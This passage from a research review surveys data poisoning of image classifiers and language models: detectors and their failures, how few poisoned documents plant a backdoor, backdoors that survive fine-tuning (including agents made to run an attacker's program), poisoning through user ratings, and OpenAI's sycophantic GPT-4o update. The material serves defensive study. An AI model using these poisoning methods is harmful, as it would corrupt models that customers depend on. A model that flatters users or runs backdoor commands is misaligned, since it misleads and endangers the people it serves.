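$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \geq \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for some $\delta > 0$ and every other feature $\phi$ that also appears in $p$ examples. The trigger must be strongest at one particular value of $k$, and the sum above doesn't guarantee that.

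One detector of poisoned data estimates how much each training example raises the model's output for every other example, then searches for groups whose members raise each other's outputs the most. Poisoned pictures form such a group because each one teaches the model the trigger that the others carry. The detector scores every example by how often it appears in these groups, and the defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

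The researchers tested the new detector on eight attacks, all on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the model's accuracy on pictures with the trigger was between 11 and 76 per cent. After the researchers removed the highest-scoring tenth of the data (a fifth in one case), it was between 83 and 85 per cent. The method that looks for harm to accuracy did slightly better on six of the eight attacks, but the new detector was more consistent. Using the new detector lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

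In one of the eight cases, the detector worked only after an adjustment. The researchers had falsely labelled 5 per cent of the images, and the estimated strength barely distinguished poisoned from clean examples, scoring 61 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The other seven cases scored at least 97. The researchers had trained each model on half of the data, which still contained about 1,250 poisoned images. Adding one more made no measurable difference, probably because the model had already learned the trigger. When they trained each model on 30 per cent of the data instead, the score rose to 99. They could see the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know.

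The method also required training 100,000 models per experiment, which is feasible for small images but not for large language models. The assumption can mislead, too. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one. That makes sense if the aim is to remove the most exploitable feature. But a provider checking whether someone has tampered with its data would learn only that a group of examples has a strong influence, which may also be true of the rare dog breed.

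### Phantom Transfer, a test on language models

Most of these experiments used images or simple classifiers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested defences on language models that they had fine-tuned on about 52,000 poisoned request-and-answer pairs. The pairs appeared only to teach the models to answer briefly. One describes an API (a way for programs to communicate) as "A software intermediary." Yet the models developed a preference for one of four targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. To measure this, the researchers asked 50 versions of a question about the model's favourite in some category and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on comparable clean data almost never named it.

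The researchers tried eleven treatments of the data, including a control that removed a random tenth. Others included a search for unusual word frequencies, detectors such as spectral signatures and activation clustering, and a language model used as a judge. The strictest version of the judge was given the target and an explanation of how the attack worked. Another treatment used a language model to rewrite every answer. Neither the word-frequency search nor the judge ever found more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples. The word-frequency search flagged poisoned examples only slightly more often than clean ones, 3.6 per cent of which it flagged by mistake.

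The judge mostly caught examples with visible hints of the target. One example it removed from the data favouring the United Kingdom was a party checklist that mentioned "bin liners". The table shows how often two models still named the target after training on the treated data.

| Model | Target | A random tenth removed | Judge told about the attack | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
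| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal, which understates how much the rewriting helped. Rewriting lowered the average rate across the eight rows from 58 to 36 per cent, while the judge lowered it to 51. With only 50 questions per figure, a ten-point difference in a single row could be chance. Still, no treatment reliably removed the effect.

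The researchers also trained a classifier on labelled examples of the poison, which no real defender would have. It sorted examples into five groups, one clean and one for each target, and got about 30 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Filtering with it eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 mini, but the other three preferences remained at 34 to 56 per cent.

The judge found every poisoned example in several other attacks, including one that marked its examples with an odd made-up word, so the failures don't mean that the defences were badly built. The word-frequency search also found every example marked with that word, but none of the poison in an attack based on Israeli dishes. The test may underestimate the detectors that look for clusters, because they used representations from a general-purpose text model instead of the model that had trained on the poison.

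The attack had an unusual advantage in the main experiments because every fine-tuning example was poisoned. In a smaller test, the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, and 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Such heavy poisoning is realistic for a provider that buys a whole dataset from a dishonest seller, but less so for one that collects examples from thousands of strangers. The answers were also short, which suits only some uses, and the researchers didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning.

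Audits of the finished models sometimes caught the attack. When the researchers asked the models directly about their preferences, a second language model flagged a problem in all tests of the attacked model and 30 per cent of tests of a clean one. An automated auditing tool found little difference between the attacked and clean models. The audits that had worked were much less effective on a backdoored version, which showed the preference for Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan.

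*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of a different attack at a lower poisoning rate, with 100 poisoned examples mixed into 5,040 legitimate ones. Most detectors again found nothing. The best one missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison found with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers had set the detectors to flag 2 per cent of the data, roughly the true poisoning rate, which a real defender wouldn't know.

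### What the argument doesn't rule out

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument concerns detection from a dataset's content alone, and it doesn't show that every poisoned item is undetectable. In experiments, SPECTRE found nearly all the poison in six attacks, and the judge in *Phantom Transfer* recognised several other attacks without a mistake. Making poisoned data look normal takes effort and may make an attack less effective. Simple defences can still catch attackers who don't know or care about them.

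Provenance, the record of where data came from, can also separate cases that look the same. If all 500 pictures of cats in hats came from one new account in a single night, that would be a reason for suspicion, even though the pictures themselves are harmless. A legitimate source, such as a pet-costume website, would have an address and a history. None of the detectors tested here used provenance, so their failures don't show how well it would work.

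A trusted sample from the same source is of limited help in detecting contamination. It can show that cats in hats have become ten times as common, but not whether the increase comes from an attacker or a legitimate cause such as Halloween. In *Phantom Transfer*, the strictest word-frequency search found only 4 to 5 per cent of the poison, even though it could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset.

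A provider may not always need to know where a feature came from. If adding a tennis ball to an image changes a classifier's answer, that is a weakness whether or not anyone planted it. Tao and colleagues recommend treating natural and planted backdoors alike, and they report that retraining removed the backdoors in their study and reduced accuracy by less than 2 per cent. This approach wouldn't help with a planted opinion, however, unless the provider had already decided what the model's opinion should be.

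### What strict filtering does to rare data

Providers could filter more strictly, but they would lose legitimate data. A filter as good as SPECTRE was on the earlier attacks would remove about 98 per cent of the poison and 0.2 per cent of the clean data. In a set of ten million items with 250 poisoned ones, it would remove about 245 poisoned items and 20,000 legitimate ones, so more than 98 per cent of the removed items would be legitimate. When Khaddaj and colleagues' detector removed a tenth of the data to deal with a poisoning rate of 1.5 per cent, at least 85 per cent of the removed images were clean.

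Detectors remove unusual data, which can include rare legitimate data. Losing 20,000 items out of ten million this way could therefore do more harm than losing them at random, which would hardly matter. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features a model needs to handle new cases appear in only a few training examples. A hospital's few records of a rare disease, for example, might be far from the average, form their own small cluster and strongly affect the model, so they could set off three of the detectors at once. Without those records, the model might do worse on patients with that disease while its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

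Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of loss. When Qi and colleagues ran spectral signatures on a dataset without any poison, it removed 15 per cent of the images, but the retrained model's accuracy fell only from 92.0 to 90.9 per cent. That average doesn't show whether the loss was spread evenly or fell on a few kinds of image. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for training data that combines different types of media, warns that removing data from some sources at higher rates than others could change the mix of what remains. It adds that an item's removal shouldn't be treated as proof that its contributor was malicious. A provider that automatically blocked the accounts behind removed items would tend to shut out the contributors whose data is least like everyone else's.

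## How much contaminated data it takes to change a model

A provider that can't filter out every poisoned item needs to know how many it can tolerate. If the effect of poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the training data, more data protects the model, because an attacker has to contribute more items to reach the same share. If the effect depends on the number of poisoned items, more data gives no protection and may even help the attacker, who then has more places to plant the same few items.

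Many experiments don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset, because researchers report only the share. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), for example, an attack on models that reason step by step succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time when 2 per cent of the training data was poisoned. The owner of a dataset ten times as large can't tell from this result whether an attacker would need ten times as many poisoned examples.

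### The experiment with 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data separately. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each training set and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

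The poison planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during the initial training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests shows up only after the model has learned to refuse them. The researchers had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how improbable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

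With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data for the smallest and the largest model, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

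The poisoning rate fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked about equally well. The models learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had been trained on far more clean text by then.

The team checked the result with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a version saved halfway through. At poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. It took more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of examples processed before each parameter update. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, but they didn't test this directly.

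Fine-tuning gave a similar picture. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They fitted a formula to the results, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset, $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples, and ASR the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that the model answers when the trigger is present:

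$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80 per cent, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number of poisoned examples hardly changes, but their share of the dataset falls from 3 per cent to 0.034 per cent. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, 50 to 90 poisoned ones raised the success rate above 80 per cent. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the provider trains the model. When the researchers varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, that number ranged from 20 at the highest setting to 90 at the lowest.

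### Why clean data doesn't dilute a rare trigger

A simplified model that learns only by counting can explain why extra clean text made so little difference. Suppose the attacker's continuation follows a certain phrase in $n_p$ poisoned documents, and something else follows it in $n_c$ clean ones. The model then gives the attacker's continuation the probability

$$p = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}$$

If the phrase is a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text, $n_c$ is zero and $p$ is 1, however large the dataset is. If the attacker plants an opinion instead, clean documents will cover the same subject. Suppose that one clean document in a million compares two car makers, and an attacker adds 250 documents that favour one of them. A dataset of 100 million documents contains 100 clean comparisons, so $p$ is 71 per cent. A dataset of 10 billion contains 10,000, so $p$ falls to 2.4 per cent.

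Real models don't count like this. They generalise from similar phrases and need repeated updates to learn anything new, which may be why 100 documents failed. The arithmetic still suggests that the effect on an opinion or a fact depends on the contaminated share of the text on that subject. A subject that few people write about would then be almost as exposed as a rare trigger, like the small supplier's name in the SpamBayes example.

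That may also explain how tiny overall rates of contamination can change the factual claims in a model's answers. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a language model's training data at a rate of 0.001 per cent. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8 per cent. Scores on standard language tests didn't change. It is unclear from the review whether the increase is relative or in percentage points, so it is hard to judge how many patients would notice. But 0.001 per cent of all tokens could be a sizeable part of the training data about one treatment.

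### Damage that follows the share

In the HalfLife study's training runs, a planted preference between brands grew with the poisoning rate. The preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, which had no trigger in the main version, also depended on the proportion of poisoned examples. In both cases, the poisoned examples competed with ordinary data on the same questions or in the same form.

General degradation meets the most competition, because the poison works against everything else the model learns. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured it by training pairs of models that differed only in whether their data was corrupted. They compared the two models' perplexity on clean text and found that the relative increase followed a power law in the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$:

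$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The law depends on the share of bad text in the dataset, so a fixed amount does less harm in a larger dataset if $C$ and $a$ stay the same.

The exponent $a$ measures how quickly the harm fades as the share falls. In the simplest theory it should be 2. A small share of poison shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Clean performance peaks at the original parameters and is flat there, so the drop in performance grows with the square of the shift. Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare, extreme examples in natural data. Both $C$ and $a$ increased with model size. At low rates these increases have opposite effects on the damage, so larger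 models aren't simply more fragile.

The researchers wanted general damage large enough to measure, so they used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do. A project such as Poison Fountain needs more bad text as the amount of clean data grows.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can also help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, without that instruction, never answered in German after training on these lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

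The longer training didn't cause this, since the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4 per cent of answers. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and disappeared when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model, and a version with two weights is enough to see how it works. Let $a$ be how strongly the model associates German with the task of listing numbers, and $b$ how strongly it associates German with the name Michael. Training on $P$ poisoned and $C$ clean examples looks for the weights that minimise

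$$P(1-a-b)^2 + C a^2 + \lambda_a a^2 + \lambda_b b^2$$

The $\lambda$ terms stand for the resistance of training to large weights. The poisoned examples need $a + b$ to be close to 1, but they don't determine how to divide it, because the task and the name always occur together. If the model can attach German to the task more easily than to the name, $\lambda_a$ is smaller than $\lambda_b$ and most of the weight goes to $a$. Clean examples contain the task without the German, so they push $a$ towards zero. The solution for the name is

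$$b = \frac{P}{P + \lambda_b + \dfrac{P\lambda_b}{C + \lambda_a}}$$

For example, if $\lambda_a = 1$ and $\lambda_b = 9$, then $b$ is 0.10 with 100 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 1,000 clean examples raises it to 0.91. With only 5 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones, $b$ is 0.36, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

Experiments also showed such a minimum. In one, the poison was outdated bird names, and the trait was answering like someone from the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, the model Gemma-3-4b-it showed the trait in 77 per cent of answers when the trigger was present. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size, it did so in 8 per cent.

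Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data had a similar contrast. For every harmful request with a trigger and a harmful answer, it included a harmful request without a trigger, answered with a refusal. Clean examples like these are consistent with the rule the attacker wants to teach, and they help the model learn when it applies. A provider that tests a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong, even if the batch would plant a backdoor as part of the full dataset.

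### Why some targets need less poison

An attacker who wants a single mistake, such as the wrong label for one image, may find it easy or nearly impossible depending on the image. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that average success rates hide this difference. They slightly altered 1 per cent of an image classifier's 50,000 training images without changing any labels. They tried to make the classifier put each of 100 pictures of planes into each of the nine other classes, testing each combination eight times.

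On average, 79 per cent of attempts succeeded. But attempts succeeded every time for 59 per cent of the combinations, and less than 40 per cent of the time for 17 per cent of them. The tests favoured the attacker, who knew the clean data, the model design and the training method.

A picture is harder to attack if the model learns it early and reliably. To measure this, the researchers trained 100 clean models from different random starting points, each for 40 passes through the data, and recorded after every pass whether the model classified the picture correctly. The picture's score is the share of the 4,000 answers that were correct. Attacks on low-scoring pictures succeeded 94 per cent of the time. For high-scoring pictures, the success rate was as low as 47 per cent for some classes. A picture whose predicted class keeps changing during clean training is already close to the boundary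 between two classes, so a small shift is enough to change its classification.

The amount of poison needed also depends on which wrong class the attacker wants. For each picture and wrong class, Xu and colleagues calculated the smallest single change to a clean model's parameters that would cause the mistake. They then applied an earlier theorem that gives a minimum poisoning rate for reaching the changed parameters. That minimum depends on how strongly the clean data pulls the model back towards the correct answer, because the poison has to balance that pull.

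A provider can calculate these scores without carrying out an attack, so it could look for its most exposed cases in advance. The scores don't apply to backdoors, which the researchers left out because the difficulty of planting one depends mostly on the trigger.

### Poison that survives later training

Providers usually fine-tune a language model before customers use it, so poisoned pre-training data affects customers only if its effects survive fine-tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers and on preference feedback.

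Three of their four attacks survived fine-tuning. In the first, poisoned models produced gibberish after a trigger in up to 100 per cent of cases. In the second, a trigger made them repeat the confidential instructions in their prompts, and those with more than a billion parameters did this more than clean models did under a handwritten attack. The third used no trigger and planted beliefs, such as that Texas is smaller than California. The fourth was meant to make models answer harmful requests after a trigger, but the poisoned models showed no measurable increase in unsafe answers after fine-tuning. The trigger still changed their output, which often became incoherent, and the researchers suggest the models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly.

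The gibberish attack survived even at a contamination rate of 0.001 per cent, or a million tokens, but the researchers found no clear effect at a tenth of that. They trained all their models on the same amount of text, so they couldn't separate the effect of the number of contaminated tokens from that of the rate. Their threshold, between 100,000 and a million tokens, still fits quite well with the later experiment, where Souly and colleagues found a threshold between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents).

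Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic later training. In their other experiments, clean data weakened the backdoors when it came after the poison, but made little difference when mixed in with it. The German-switching backdoor in Pythia faded slowly as training continued on clean text. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to almost nothing.

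The researchers also tried to imitate safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30 per cent. In Pythia, the success rate fell almost to zero. Because this training targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, the results probably overstate how well general fine-tuning would remove a backdoor. Earlier work they cite found that backdoors fine-tuned into one of Anthropic's Claude models survived later standard training, particularly in larger models.

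The effects of some poisoned data hardly fade with further training. In *Thought-Transfer*, further fine-tuning on clean data reduced an attack's success rate only from 81 to 80 per cent. Two rounds of preference tuning reduced the success rate from 60 to 51 per cent, but also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 64 to 51 per cent.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the most extensive test of persistence. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. After the poisoned initial training, each model went through three clean training stages: fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for solving tasks.

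At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 93 per cent of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. It ran the command in 51 per cent of single attempts. A trigger made of rare characters worked for only 10.5 per cent of prompts, even with 32 attempts. The attack didn't lower scores on ordinary tasks, and the agents almost never ran the command without the trigger.

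Fine-tuning can make a backdoor easier to see. Right after initial training, the 4-billion-parameter models ran the command for only 30 per cent of the prompts with the ordinary trigger, probably because they hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. The first stage of fine-tuning on clean data raised that to 92 per cent, and the next two stages hardly changed it. A test of the base model could therefore have underestimated the danger to customers.

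The most effective poison was plain prose that stated the link between trigger and command. In the HalfLife study, by contrast, prose that favoured one brand had no measurable effect on the largest model after fine-tuning. One likely reason is that ordinary text often compares brands but doesn't mention an invented rule. This is a guess, because the studies also used different models and fine-tuning data.

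### Fewer documents and larger models

In the agent experiments, 250 documents had no effect after later training, whatever the model size or trigger. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' result, since the behaviour was more complicated and the test came after three more stages of training. The documents were also much shorter, averaging about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained some 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. Even with 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250, the attack worked for at most 1.4 per cent of prompts.

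Nobody has established whether the amount of contaminated data needed to change a model should be counted in documents or tokens. The choice greatly affects the earlier estimate that an attacker might need to try about 190,000 crawled pages to get 250 comments into a dataset. At about 50 tokens each, those comments would contain 12,500 tokens, or 3 per cent of the number of tokens in the 250 documents used in the experiment.

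Neither the number nor the rate of contaminated documents predicted the agent results well at low doses. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked for 0.6 per cent of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8 per cent in the middle one and 0.8 per cent in the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs at the higher dose varied widely. In three runs with the ordinary trigger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate ranged from 24 to 84 per cent.

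No one appears to have published a repeat of the 250-document experiment on a model larger than 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the experiment only made models output gibberish, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex behaviour, such as leaking data.

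Some evidence suggests that size won't protect larger models. All three agent models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, yet the ordinary trigger's success rate rose from 13 per cent in the smallest model to 52 per cent in the middle one and 93 per cent in the largest. Souly and colleagues note that larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could offset any weakening of the poison by the additional clean data. If the two effects cancelled out between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, they might not do so at a hundred times that size, and the number of poisoned examples needed could then rise or fall.

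Many providers now include a stage between initial training and fine-tuning that gives more weight to high-quality data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists the stage's effect on poisoning as unknown.

In the table, a dash means that there is no result to report.

| Study | Aim | Model size (parameters) | Amount of poison | Effect | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
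| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.6–7 billion | 0.1% of tokens | Up to 100% of answers | Survived, even at 0.001% |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | False or biased beliefs, no trigger | 0.6–7 billion | 0.1% of tokens | More answers favoured the attacker's choice | Survived |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | 0.6–7 billion | 0.1% of tokens | No measurable rise in unsafe answers | Did not survive |
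| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.6–13 billion | 250 documents (0.0035% to 0.00016% of tokens) | Worked at every size | Not tested |
| Souly and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger, planted in fine-tuning | 8 billion | About 30 examples in 1,000, or 34 in 100,000 | 80% success, by the fitted formula | Almost gone after 100,000 clean examples |
| *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, on Alber and colleagues | False medical claims | – | 0.001% of training data | Harmful answers up 4.8% | – |
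| Halder and colleagues | General degradation | Several sizes, including 774 million | Varying share of tokens | Perplexity rose as a power of the share | – |
| Clarke and colleagues | German answers after a trigger, planted in fine-tuning | 8 billion | 5,000 examples, alone or with 100,000 clean ones | 0% alone, 72% with clean data | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Wrong label for one image | Image classifier | 1% of images | 79% on average, with wide variation | – |
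| *Thought-Transfer* | Targeted errors in reasoning models | 3 billion in one test | 2% | Over 80% | 81% to 80% after clean fine-tuning, 60% to 51% after preference tuning |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Running the attacker's command after an ordinary trigger | 0.6–4 billion | 0.1% of tokens | 13% to 93% of prompts, with 32 attempts each | Survived three stages |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | The same, with either trigger | 0.6–4 billion | 250 documents | None | No effect after later training |

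## How contamination in shared data reaches customers' models

The same few hundred poisoned items can harm one customer or millions, depending on which of four arrangements a provider uses to build its models. The arrangements differ in who receives the contaminated model and how much of the training a customer can see or change.

### Ratings and the shared model

Every customer of a shared model gets whatever its contributors have taught it. Customers see the model's answers but not the data behind them, and they often don't know what the provider changed in the latest version. They can test the model on their own questions or stop using it, but they can't correct it. Users contribute most directly through preference feedback. An episode at OpenAI in April 2025 shows how ratings can affect a widely used model even when nobody is attacking it.

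According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

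OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. It adds that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The ratings were probably one cause among several, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. This was not data poisoning, because the users were giving honest opinions.

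OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so a bias towards flattery would have improved both the training score and the test result. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance and had explained too little in its release notes, which left users to discover the change for themselves.

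### Deliberate ratings from one user

The ratings in the GPT-4o episode came from many people. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single user with an ordinary account could change a model for everyone. Such a user can't write training examples, because the model writes all the answers. The user controls only the questions and the ratings.

Ratings work by selecting among the model's own answers. The attacker asks questions to which the model sometimes gives a normal answer and sometimes the false one, then rates the false ones up. A simplified model with only two possible answers shows why the false answer must be neither too rare nor too common. Suppose the model gives it with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is a score that training can raise or lower. The effect of a small change in the score is

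$$\frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p)$$

The product of the two answers' probabilities is largest, at 0.25, when the answers are equally likely. If the false answer appears once in a thousand tries, the product is about 0.001. An answer that never appears can't be rated. The researchers found questions that drew the false answer from GPT-5, one of OpenAI's models, 43 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 200 false answers to praise would have to ask roughly 465 questions.

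Hillel and colleagues built training data to imitate the records such a user would leave, and used it to train open models with 7 billion parameters rather than attack a live service. Most runs used 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary ratings. They mainly trained with KTO, which learns from single ratings such as a thumbs-up, but also used DPO, which learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

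To find an upper limit on the effect, the researchers first put false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user couldn't do. The model then chose the false statement in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of open answers. Its score on a short general knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent, so a provider that monitored only general ability would not have noticed the contamination.

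The attack through ratings alone did less. The table gives the share of answers that followed the attacker, with KTO training.

| What the attacker planted | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | From 5% to 51% or 65%, in two versions of the attack | No effect with up to 5,000 training examples |
| False financial news | From 34% to 81% | No effect with up to 5,000 training examples |
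| Insecure program code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the multiple-choice figures overstate the effect users would see. For the invented facts and the news, open answers didn't change even when 40 per cent of the training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16 per cent of open answers were false.

The insecure code is more worrying. The planted flaw switches off the check that a website is genuine, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. The model could already write such code, and the researchers suggest that making an existing behavior more common is easier than teaching a new fact. A customer whose programmers use a shared coding assistant could receive the flaw in working code that they have no particular reason to inspect.

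With DPO, the effect on the invented facts was about 11 per cent in multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent in open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but it is far below 51 or 65 per cent. At most, it shows that the attack isn't limited to one training method.

### Two hundred ratings among millions

A 10 per cent share of all ratings would be very hard for one person to reach on a large service. OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, though it didn't say how many of them rated answers. If one in a thousand rated one answer a week, there would be 500,000 ratings a week. Two hundred hostile ratings would be 0.04 per cent of the total, and a 10 per cent share would take more than 55,000. A provider would also have a good chance of noticing one account that asked hundreds of similar questions.

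The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data, as in Souly and colleagues' work on backdoors. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples into 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73 per cent of multiple-choice questions. They suggest that the ordinary ratings don't cancel the hostile ones because the two concern different subjects. But 1 per cent is about 25 times the rate in the ChatGPT example, and the test again used multiple choice, so the evidence doesn't show that one user could plant a false fact in ChatGPT's everyday answers. It gives more reason for concern about smaller services that retrain on a few thousand ratings, especially if an attacker wants to reinforce a bad habit the model already has.

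Hostile ratings are also mixed with honest ones that look odd. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied users' comments to chatbots in two collections of real conversations. Praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. In one collection, from a site where people compare models, many of the praised answers came from attempts to make the model break its rules, and users gave the praise to encourage the model. The feedback was typed comments rather than button clicks, but a provider that treated every strange answer with a good rating as an attack would wrongly flag many people who were only playing with the model.

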